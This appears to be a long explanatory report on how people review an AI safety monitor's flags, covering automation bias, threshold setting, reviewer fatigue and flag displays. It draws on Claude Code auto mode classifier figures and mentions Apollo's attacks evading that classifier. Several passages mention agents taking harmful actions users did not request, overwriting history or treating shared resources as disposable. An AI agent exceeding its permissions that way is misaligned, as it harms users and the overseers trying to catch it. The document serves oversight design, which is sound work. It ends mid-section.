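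The car and power-station stories also pointed to a preference for action. In the power-station story, either the computer or the gauges indicated that an emergency shutdown was needed, while the other source showed no problem. Students leaned towards whichever source indicated a shutdown, with an average of 0.36 when it was the computer and −0.38 when it was the gauges. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be a preference for acting. A flag is a prompt to act, so a reviewer who escalates a false flag could be deferring to the monitor or showing a preference for action.

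Sharing a job with a machine may also make people feel less responsible for it. In the flight task, students who made more errors of both kinds were more likely to agree afterwards that the aid had let them offload responsibility. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs made about as many errors as students working alone.

In that follow-up, neither telling students that they must verify every prompt nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made a significant difference. Explaining omission and commission errors to students reduced the number of wrong prompts they followed from an average of 3.8 out of six under ordinary training to 2.6, but it did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. A plausible reason is that each prompt can remind people of the explanation, but nothing reminds them when no prompt appears.

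Divided attention explains the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues observed well, since it vanished when people had only one task. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single tasks too, such as reading scans and heart traces. So competing tasks can make people less vigilant, but people can follow bad advice even when they have only one task. Time pressure is a separate problem. In an experiment Mosier describes, pilots took longer and checked more when information conflicted, but they searched less thoroughly and diagnosed less accurately when they were short of time.

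Some people follow a machine because they give it more authority than it has earned. In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, participants saw a stranger's past behaviour and then decided whether to cooperate with them. Among participants who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

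This seems to conflict with the finding that Skitka's students treated computers and gauges alike, but those students knew how accurate each source was, while Klingbeil's participants had little information beyond the label. If that explains the difference, a reviewer who knows how often each type of flag is correct should be less influenced by knowing that an AI system raised it.

A person can also look at contrary evidence without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) discuss this possibility in a review of complacency and automation bias, but they found little evidence on whether people who see contrary information weigh it wrongly or neglect it, as Jovchevski and colleagues note. The pilots' phantom memories fit either explanation, as well as the simpler one that the pilots never looked and later filled in what they expected. A record of which displays the pilots looked at would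 rule out some of these explanations. To find out whether a reviewer took in a passage, a team would have to ask them what it contained soon after they read it.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias by how people treat contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, people follow the machine's prompt or its silence without looking at evidence they could easily have checked. In strong automation bias, they pay attention to the evidence but follow the machine anyway.

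A reviewer shows weak bias by escalating a flagged deletion without opening the transcript, when the transcript contains the user's request for it. A reviewer who reads and understands the request but still escalates, only because the monitor flagged the deletion as sabotage, shows strong bias. The same distinction applies when the monitor raises no flag. A reviewer with weak bias leaves an odd command unread because it wasn't flagged, while one with strong bias notices the command, finds it suspicious and lets it pass because they take the missing flag to mean it is fine.

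In both kinds, the contrary evidence has to be accessible, which Jovchevski and colleagues take to mean that a person with the right expertise could recognise it with proper effort. If a reviewer has 20 seconds per flag and the user's request is on page 90, missing the request is the fault of whoever set the workload, not a case of automation bias.

Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias as a kind of negligence. They think strong bias is wrong for the further reason that the person hands over a judgement they had a duty to make, which compromises their autonomy. They also mention that long reliance on automation can erode skill. A team that runs flag review would need different remedies for the two biases. Making the user's request easier to find could help a reviewer who hadn't looked for it, but wouldn't help one who had read it and deferred to the monitor.

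In the 2003 Iraq War, operators of the Patriot missile system fired on a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. Investigations found that the operators had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, even though they had seen errors in some of its displays.

A pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) is the main medical evidence for strong bias. Twenty-eight pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first by themselves and then with AI advice. In 67 of their 560 estimates with advice, they adopted an AI answer that contradicted their own. The change improved the estimate in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in the other 38, about 7% of all 560. Time pressure didn't make changes from correct to wrong more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

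### When it is sensible to follow the monitor

The pathologists who gave up correct answers may have acted reasonably, because they couldn't know which of their estimates were correct. If the AI had usually been more accurate than they were, changing their minds when it disagreed could have been sensible, even though they would sometimes have given up a correct answer. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this objection to the idea of strong automation bias. On this view, people who override their own evidence merely lack confidence in it, and nobody who was sure that the machine was wrong would follow it.

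They reply that trust in a system is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, whatever the user's confidence. In their example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant high-risk, and the officer defers to it because it has usually been right, despite knowing that its data under-represent people with this kind of income. Jovchevski and colleagues would call the decision biased if it turned out to be wrong, even though the officer trusted the system more than their own opinion.

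The example is persuasive because the officer knew that the system was weak on this kind of case. For the same reason, the decision would have been just as poor if the applicant had later defaulted. Confidence still matters, though. Suppose a monitor is right on 90% of test cases and a reviewer on 80%, whether the cases are safe or unsafe, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the monitor is right 69% of the time, so the reviewer will do better by deferring to it. But if the reviewer feels certain about some of the cases and is right on 95% of those, the monitor is right in only 32% of disagreements about them, and the reviewer should keep their own judgment.

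The harm each error would do also matters. In Skitka's power-station story, some students followed the less reliable source and shut the reactor down, which can be rational even though the other source was more accurate. Suppose a computer that is right 80% of the time reports overheating, and gauges that are right 90% of the time show none. If there was a 50% chance of overheating beforehand and the two sources err independently, the chance of real overheating is still 31%. Shutting down is the better choice if ignoring real overheating would do more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a needless shutdown.

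Skipping a check isn't always wrong either, because checking takes time and someone with other work may do better to accept a few errors. This is a weak defence of the students in the flight task, though, because the gauges were on the same screen and were always right. If the students with the aid had skipped checks in order to steer, they should have tracked their target better than students without it, but they didn't.

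The pathology figures don't show whether the pathologists deferred to the AI too often or in the wrong cases. Changing their minds did slightly more harm than good (38 changes to 29), but a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if each change were equally likely to help or hurt. Judging their reliance would also require knowing how often they kept their own answer when they disagreed with the AI, and who was right in those cases.

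To tell bias from sensible deference, a team needs to record the reviewer's own judgement and confidence before they see the monitor's verdict. It also needs to record their final decision, which evidence they opened and the correct answer. With enough disagreements between reviewer and monitor, the team can sort them by type of flag and by the reviewer's confidence. A sensible reviewer defers more often on the types of flag the monitor gets right and less often when their own confidence is well founded, while a biased reviewer defers about as often however accurate the monitor is on that type.

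The team could also show reviewers identical verdicts with identical track records, some attributed to the monitor and some to a colleague. If reviewers follow the verdicts attributed to the monitor more often, they are responding to the label.

People sometimes defer to a machine they doubt because doing so protects them from blame. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that software for assessing defendants was very reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced their professional risk. A reviewer may likewise escalate a flag they believe is false because they won't be blamed for agreeing with the monitor. If reviewers privately rate a flag as false but escalate it mainly when their names are attached to the decision, the team should look at how it assigns blame before concluding that they trust the monitor too much.

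### What each error leaves in the records

A review log records flags, so it usually contains no evidence of misplaced trust in silence. Teams are most likely to find that evidence in transcripts that a reviewer opened for some other reason. After an incident is discovered, the team can search for earlier reviews of the same transcript and check whether the reviewer scrolled as far as the unsafe action. A single case where the reviewer reached the action but missed it proves little, since the action may have been hard to recognise. If other reviewers usually notice it in a copy of the transcript without any flags, the flag elsewhere in the transcript probably drew the first reviewer's attention away. The flight and mammogram experiments were informative because they included the same comparison with unaided readers.

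When reviewers follow a wrong flag, they escalate a case that investigators later close as harmless. Counting these cases is not enough, because most escalations of a rare kind of misconduct will be false alarms even if reviewers do everything right. The team should look at the closed cases where the transcript contained decisive evidence of innocence, such as a user's explicit request, and examine how the reviewer handled that evidence.

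| What the log shows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The reviewer never opened the passage | Weak automation bias, or too little time |
| The reviewer opened it, but their note omits or misreports it | They looked without taking it in |
| The note describes it correctly and cites the monitor's verdict as the reason to escalate | Strong automation bias, sensible deference or fear of blame |
| The note cites supporting evidence that is not in the transcript | Something like the pilots' phantom memory |

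Timing can help explain the ambiguous entries. If unopened passages are common only in weeks with a long queue, workload is a better explanation than excessive trust. If they are just as common in quiet weeks, reviewers have probably got into the habit of not looking. This habit may develop gradually, so the team should compare a reviewer's first months with later ones, bearing in mind that experienced reviewers can find the relevant passage faster.

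Reviewers should write their notes while the transcript is still open and link each piece of evidence to the line where it appears. The pilots who remembered fire indicators that were never there sincerely believed their own accounts. A reviewer interviewed a month after a mistaken escalation could just as sincerely describe something the agent never did.

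## Setting the flagging threshold and the reviewer's workload

How well reviewers read flags depends on how many they get and how many of those are false. Lowering a monitor's threshold increases both, so the threshold can't be set using only the cost rule, which assumes that reviewers read every flag equally well.

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks and simulated baggage screening. Anthropic's study of people approving an agent's commands is closer to flag review, though its participants never saw a monitor's flag.

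### Judging a threshold by its extra flags

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a loose setting and a tight one. Claude Code is the company's coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's riskier actions before they run, so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. A fast first stage tends to block, and a second stage reasons in writing about whatever the first flagged.

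| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions flagged (10,000 actions from employees' sessions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

To choose between the two settings, a team should look at the flags that only the loose one raises. If 10 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous, the second stage removes about 8,100 false flags and one correct one. About 1 in 8,000 of the extra flags is therefore correct, well below the 1 in 1,001 needed to justify investigating them in the earlier cost example. If 100 of every 100,000 actions were dangerous, about 1 in 780 would be correct, and the extra flags would be worth investigating.

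A team should keep lowering the threshold only while the flags this adds are worth investigating on their own. The share of correct flags in the whole queue can hide the fact that the added flags are not worth investigating, because the more reliable flags raise the average.

How much a false flag matters also depends on who deals with it. When auto mode blocks a safe action, the agent usually finds another way to do the job. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Designers can therefore accept many more false alarms from a classifier like this than from a monitor whose flags all go to a person.

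A lower threshold won't prevent every miss. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the project's history.

### How false alarms and misses change people's behaviour

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published as a journal article in 2007) compared the two kinds of error directly. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, which showed a system failure in half of the 80 trials.

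One group of students had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and the other two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
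|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.8 s | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |
| Share of the alarm's errors that students repeated | – | – | 35% | 5% |

Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to it as quickly as students with the perfect alarm. When their alarm was silent, they watched the gauge and caught 95% of the failures it missed. False alarms reduced compliance, as in other studies of the cry-wolf effect. Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm took 1.7 seconds to respond even to true alarms, probably because they checked the gauge first.

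False alarms also made students trust the alarm less when it was silent, which is harder to explain because the false-alarm-prone alarm never missed a failure. Students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. Yet they tracked the target worse during silent trials than students with the perfect alarm did, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues think false alarms may be so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as unreliable.

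The experiment probably makes misses look less harmful than they would be in flag review. The miss-prone alarm was silent in 72 trials, and 32 of those contained a failure, so students had good reason to check. Reviewers looking for rare misconduct have far less reason to search what a monitor doesn't flag, so they can't be expected to make up for its misses. The groups were also small, with about eight students each.

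Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots in a simulated flying task were much better at spotting conflicts with other aircraft when the alerts produced four false alarms for every miss (d′ of 3.4) than when the two errors were equally common (d′ of 1.9). The pilots also tracked their target about 11% more accurately. Different pilots tested each setting, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the improvement. About 70% of the alerts were still correct at the looser, four-to-one setting, but the researchers advise caution about going much looser where real events are very rare, as they usually are in flag review.

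Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed earlier experiments and estimated that an aid is worse than none if it is right less than about 70% of the time. Wickens and Colcombe put the figure at around 75%, and add that people may keep depending on an aid that falls below it.

This figure is little use for judging a monitor of AI agents, because it counts safe transcripts correctly left unflagged as well as unsafe ones correctly flagged. If one transcript in 10,000 is unsafe, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time. The estimate also compares people with an aid to people doing the same job without one, and nobody could read 100,000 transcripts unaided. Even in the gauge experiment, the type of error mattered as much as the total. Both imperfect alarms were right 60% of the time, but only students whose alarm was prone to false alarms detected failures significantly worse than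 students with no alarm.

### Missing what rarely appears

A loose threshold fills the queue with safe cases, and people tend to miss things they rarely find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate increased fourfold when the share of bags containing a target was reduced from 50% to 1%. Wolfe told KPBS (2010) that in one such experiment, people missed about 7% of weapons when 20 bags with weapons were in a stack of 40, and about 30% when the same 20 were in a stack of 2,000.

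Experience doesn't prevent the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

People are also more likely to miss the rarer types of target. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees stolen passwords every week might therefore still overlook a form of sabotage that turns up once a year.

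People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed the misses mainly to mind wandering instead. Both explanations may apply to a reviewer who has already seen many false flags that day.

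Making people search more carefully has not worked well. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to remove the effect, including making people wait before they answered, filming them and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. In their own experiments, adding extra targets whose answers the researchers knew worked better. This supports using planted cases, but the benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the extra ones.

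Tightening the threshold can also make real cases more common in the queue. Suppose Wolfe's figures applied to flag review, so that reviewers caught 93% of the unsafe cases in their queue when half the flags were correct, and 70% when one in 100 was. The team could then give up nearly a quarter of the monitor's correct flags to go from one correct flag in 100 to one in two, and reviewers would still catch as many unsafe cases.

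Few monitors would allow that trade, because it requires removing about 99% of the false flags. The effect may also be weaker in flag review, because a flag points to a particular action, while someone searching a bag has to look everywhere. Rarity is more likely to affect how well reviewers read the rest of the transcript.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Coding agents that ask permission for each command set the flagging threshold almost as low as it can go. Users see so many harmless requests that they may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

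Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. They worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did not run anything dangerous.

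The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the tester and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to calculate how often both, only the tester, only the classifier, or neither caught the command.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
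| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped less with the commands it missed.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's catch rate did not change with session length. Fatigue is a plausible reason for the testers' lower rate later in a session, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

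Fatigue also can't be the main reason for the poor result, and a shorter session would not have solved the problem, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. When the agent presents a plan for the whole task, they reject 39% of plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That seems likely, since plans come up less often and are easier to compare with what the user wants. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, without having noticed any danger. Approving 97% of prompts could also be right, if at least that share of the requested actions is harmless.

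Sixty-two per cent of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. If a team sets its flagging threshold very low, reviewers who can mute flags or close them in bulk may likewise start doing so.

Anthropic also found a difference in real sessions. Among the sessions its safety pipeline flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain some of this gap.

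The tester experiment is a poor guide to how often a flag reviewer will fail, although it is large and directly concerns people overseeing an AI agent. The testers had no real project to protect, and people might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also promoting the product that did better. The company didn't report how many safe commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked in the experiment, so readers can't tell how well either distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

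Above all, the testers had no monitor to flag the one prompt that differed from the rest, so the 13.6% measures unaided approval. A reviewer who opens a case because a monitor flagged it, and has time to read the transcript, should do better, but the experiment doesn't show how much better.

In the independent commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic itself advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

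### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers get worse as flags accumulate, a looser threshold can reduce the number of unsafe cases they catch. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, expresses this as a formula for the chance that a reviewer recognises an unsafe case:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of cases the reviewer has handled and C is their capacity. If C is 50, the reviewer catches every unsafe case among the first 50 flags. The chance of catching an unsafe case then falls by two percentage points with each flag until it reaches 20% at the 90th, and it stays at 20% after that.

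Suppose there are 10 unsafe cases. A loose threshold produces 200 flags that include all 10, spread evenly through the queue. The reviewer catches all the unsafe cases in the first 50 flags but then tires, catching about 60% of those in the next 40 and 20% of those in the last 110. Overall, the reviewer catches 48%, or about 4.8 of the 10. A tight threshold produces 40 flags that include eight of the unsafe cases, and the reviewer catches all eight. Two unsafe cases are never flagged under the tight threshold, but this is fewer than the roughly five that the reviewer misses through fatigue under the loose one.

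Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that an AI agent might take, scored for risk using fixed rules and a language model. With a capacity of 50, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while the best setting sent 72% of actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 10, the best setting sent 64% of actions and let 56% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 69% when every action was sent.

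These results depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and did not measure, as the paper states. Any curve that falls steeply enough will make it safer to send the reviewer fewer cases. In the example with 200 flags, the loose threshold would be better if the reviewer's performance declined at less than about a fifth of the assumed rate. The formula also does not allow for recovery after a break. The test cases were unusual too, since Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking.

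Anthropic's experiment casts particular doubt on the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything. If reviewers caught 17% of unsafe cases in the first 50 flags and 5% after that, they would catch about 0.8 of the 10 under the loose threshold and 1.4 under the tight one. The tight threshold would still be better, but the team's main problem would be that even fresh reviewers rarely recognised an unsafe case.

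A team can estimate its own curve by comparing how reviewers handle similar planted cases early and late in a shift. Until then, the model is a reason to test whether longer queues cause more mistakes, but not a basis for choosing a particular number of flags.

### Ways to reduce the load

There are ways to help a tired reviewer besides changing the threshold. The same example, with Turan's assumed curve, gives a rough comparison of the alternatives.

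| Arrangement | Unsafe cases caught (of 10) |
|---|---|
| 200 flags in random order, one reviewer | 4.8 |
| 200 flags split between two reviewers | 7.6 |
| 40 most suspicious flags only, one reviewer | 8.0 |
| 200 flags, most suspicious first, one reviewer | 8.7 |
| 200 flags split between four reviewers | 10.0 |

Sorting the queue works better than tightening the threshold because the reviewer reads the 40 best flags while still fresh, and then has some chance of catching the other two unsafe cases. The extra flags did harm in the original example only because they were mixed in with the better ones. Sorting is possible when flags can wait in a queue, as in offline review, but not when each action needs an immediate answer. This advantage holds only if reading 200 flags today doesn't make the reviewer less accurate tomorrow.

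Graded flags apply a similar idea to individual cases. The monitor shows how likely a problem is, for example with amber for possible and red for probable, instead of giving a single kind of alarm. *Likelihood alarm displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) tested such displays on people who did a tracking task while also checking a set of four numbers for a signal. Graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load. According to Wickens and Colcombe, detection improved when the tracking was difficult, but tracking performance did not improve.

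Later results for graded alerts were less encouraging. Wickens and Colcombe gave pilots a three-level alert and found no general benefit. In one experiment, the pilots did slightly worse at tracking with it. In four dissertation experiments, Colcombe found that graded alerts did not offset the harm that extra false alarms did to people's other tasks.

The amber alert may have given the pilots too little information, because it was correct about half the time and about half of all the aircraft were on a conflict course anyway. Grading should be more useful if the levels differ widely in how often they are correct, for example if one in ten red flags is correct and one in a thousand amber flags. A team should check those rates before adding a level, and drop any level that reviewers would handle the same way as an adjacent one.

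To use a false-alarm budget, a team decides how many false alarms it can handle and sets the threshold to match. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) did this in *CURA* with a monitor that detects when an agent operating a computer is failing at its task. They set the threshold using only successful runs, with 95% confidence that false alarms would stay within the budget. The monitor caught 42% of failures when the budget allowed false alarms on 10% of successful runs, and 56% when it allowed them on 20%.

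Those budgets would be far too generous for most flag review. Failures were common in this test (71 of 361 tasks), but with 100,000 mostly safe transcripts, a 10% budget would allow about 10,000 false flags. If reviewers can read only 50 flags, the budget has to be about 0.05%. A budget also doesn't show how many failures the monitor misses, as Kumar and colleagues emphasise. Anyone who approves a budget should therefore see its estimated hit rate. The team must also recalibrate the threshold when the agents' work changes.

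The team has to improve the monitor to catch more with the same amount of review. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not say whether false alarms increased, so some of the gain may have come from blocking more readily.

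Grouping similar cases reduces the number of decisions without discarding any flags. If 200 flags come from 40 scripts that each ran five times, the reviewer can make 40 decisions. In Turan's model, that would keep the whole queue within the reviewer's capacity. But one wrong dismissal then closes five cases. Claude Code users who permanently allow all commands that run Python are grouping far too broadly, because such a command can do almost anything. Flags should share a group only if they match on whatever makes the action safe or unsafe, such as the files affected and the user's permission.

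Hiring more reviewers is the simplest remedy, but it is expensive. In the example, two reviewers who split the loose queue catch slightly fewer cases than one reviewer with the tight queue, and it takes four to catch everything. The team could instead have two people read each case. Becker and colleagues cite one visual search study in which a second reader reduced the effect of rarity and another in which it didn't. Under heavy workloads, it may therefore be better for a second person to split the queue, although a second reading could still be worthwhile for the most serious flags.

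The team can also reserve reviewers' time for actions that can't be undone. Auto mode already works partly this way. It lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a classifier check, because users can inspect and reverse the edits later. Under the cost rule, the team should require a higher probability of harm before reviewing a reversible action, because missing a harmful one does less damage.

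This works only if someone notices the damage in time. If an agent plants a hidden weakness in a program, anyone could reverse the edit, but only after finding it, and by then customers may be using the program. Agents can also be wrong about what is reversible. Anthropic describes cases in which an agent treats a shared resource as though it were only for testing. The team should therefore decide for itself which actions count as reversible, taking into account how likely anyone is to look at them again.

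## Choosing what to show beside a flag

A reviewer who opens a flag usually sees something from the monitor before reading the transcript. It may be a bare flag, which only marks the case. The monitor can also show its suspicion score, a verdict such as "sabotage", or an explanation of how it reached that verdict. Or it can show only evidence, such as the relevant lines of the transcript and the user's instruction.

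The most thorough comparison of these options comes from fact-checking. Direct evidence about AI agents consists mainly of one small experiment in which people approved or refused an agent's next action.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences that the Gemini model had written in reply to users. Three specially trained raters had already judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority view counted as the correct answer.

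The researchers also trained a Gemini model to do the checking. It split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a rating. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and used the most common rating. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave this rating.

The AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, while the 475 people who worked without it were individually right 75.1% of the time. These people came from an online recruitment platform, which had not selected them for fact-checking skill.

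The checker was much weaker when its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it got 60.5% right, while the majority vote of the people who rated each sentence got 71.3%. Using the human majority vote for those 280 and the checker's answers for the rest gave 89.3% overall, better than either alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

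Routing by confidence also means that people never see many of the checker's mistakes. The checker made about 236 mistakes, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 uncertain sentences. Nobody would have reviewed the other 125, so even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

This is a bigger problem in flag review, where a monitor may rate well-disguised sabotage as safe with high confidence. Routing by confidence also conflicts with the cost rule when the monitor's confidence in a flag is high. Even if a monitor reports with near certainty that an agent has copied a model's weights, a person still has to decide what to do about it.

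### Nine displays of the same fact-check

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the checker could help people with the sentences that were hardest for it. They compared ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection from the checker's output. Selections that included quotations, copied word for word from web pages, always included the search results too.

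| What people saw | Accuracy when the checker was right | Accuracy when the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the checker | 71% | 61% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% (no clear change) |
| Quotations and reasoning | Higher | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and confidence | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
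| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower (about 45%) |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Two reports arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Only search results with quotations clearly improved overall accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict helped more when the checker was right, but did so much harm when it was wrong that overall accuracy was 69.8%. (The 45% in the table is worked out from that figure.)

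The likely reason is that the checker could find a useful quotation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Adding a verdict lets people copy it instead of working out what the quotation implies. Neither warnings that the output could be wrong nor a bonus equal to an hour's pay for people who reached 80% accuracy prevented this.

Search results without quotations gave people more to read but little help in finding what mattered. People took longest with this display and did no better than they did without it. The opposing reports contained twice as much text as any other display, and people may have ignored them.

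The table does not rule out harm from a verdict shown alone. The harm from a verdict with confidence only just reached statistical significance, and at least one display in the "no clear change" rows had an estimated effect almost as large.

### How the benefit faded with practice

To measure the effect on the whole system, Jain and colleagues tested the quotation display again with more ratings per sentence. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences. This brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people worked unaided.

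Practice may account for part of this gain. The 89.3% came from the first round of the study, and the 91.3% came from a later round that was open to earlier participants. In a final round with more experienced raters, the quotations added almost nothing, as the system reached 90.3% when people worked unaided and 90.5% when they saw quotations. The rounds collected different numbers of ratings per sentence, so these figures can't exactly separate the effect of practice from that of the quotations.

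Individuals working unaided had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. On the uncertain sentences they scored 74.1%, while those who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence, scored 70.0%. Flag reviewers may do the job for months, so a team that tests displays only on new recruits could choose one that makes its experienced reviewers perform worse.

Fact-checking is also only a proxy for judging an agent's conduct. People checking a fact can compare a sentence with independent websites, but much of a transcript is the agent's own writing, and no website records what a particular user meant to allow. The checker was wrong on about 40% of the uncertain sentences, whereas 99% of the hypothetical monitor's unfiltered flags are wrong.

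### When an explanation makes checking easier

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations can make people more likely to agree with an AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, and answered law school admission questions. The AI was about as accurate as they were, so following it blindly would not have helped them much.

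On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI made no significant difference (88%). On the law questions, explanations in the form of short written arguments didn't improve overall accuracy either. In both tasks, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

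The book reviews were an exception, because explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes by themselves, and they learned the correct answer after each review, so they may have become more sceptical of the AI.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

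Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, because following a highlighted line was much easier than searching a 50-by-50 grid, but it did not clearly reduce it in small and medium mazes. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than the suggestion alone. None of the 15 people shown a route that turned blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong answer, though that is a very small group.

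These results are compatible if explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make checking an answer much easier than doing the task alone, and when a wrong answer has a visible fault. A highlighted route through a large maze meets both conditions. An argument for an answer to a legal question often meets neither, because the argument for a wrong answer can be persuasive, and checking it may take as long as answering the question.

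The fact-checking results mostly fit this account. A short quotation can contradict a sentence at a glance, but a page of search results still leaves people with most of the checking to do. A verdict has the opposite effect from a short quotation, because it lets people finish without checking anything. The results on payment fit less well. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less over-reliance when people earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze, but the DeepMind bonus made no such difference. Perhaps people could always solve a maze by trying harder, but couldn't always settle a difficult fact that way.

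People's own research can also mislead them. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In another, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a model that was right three times out of four. Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers improved people's accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. Showing evidence against a flag may therefore help reviewers recognise false flags without improving their overall accuracy.

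### When a score is worth showing

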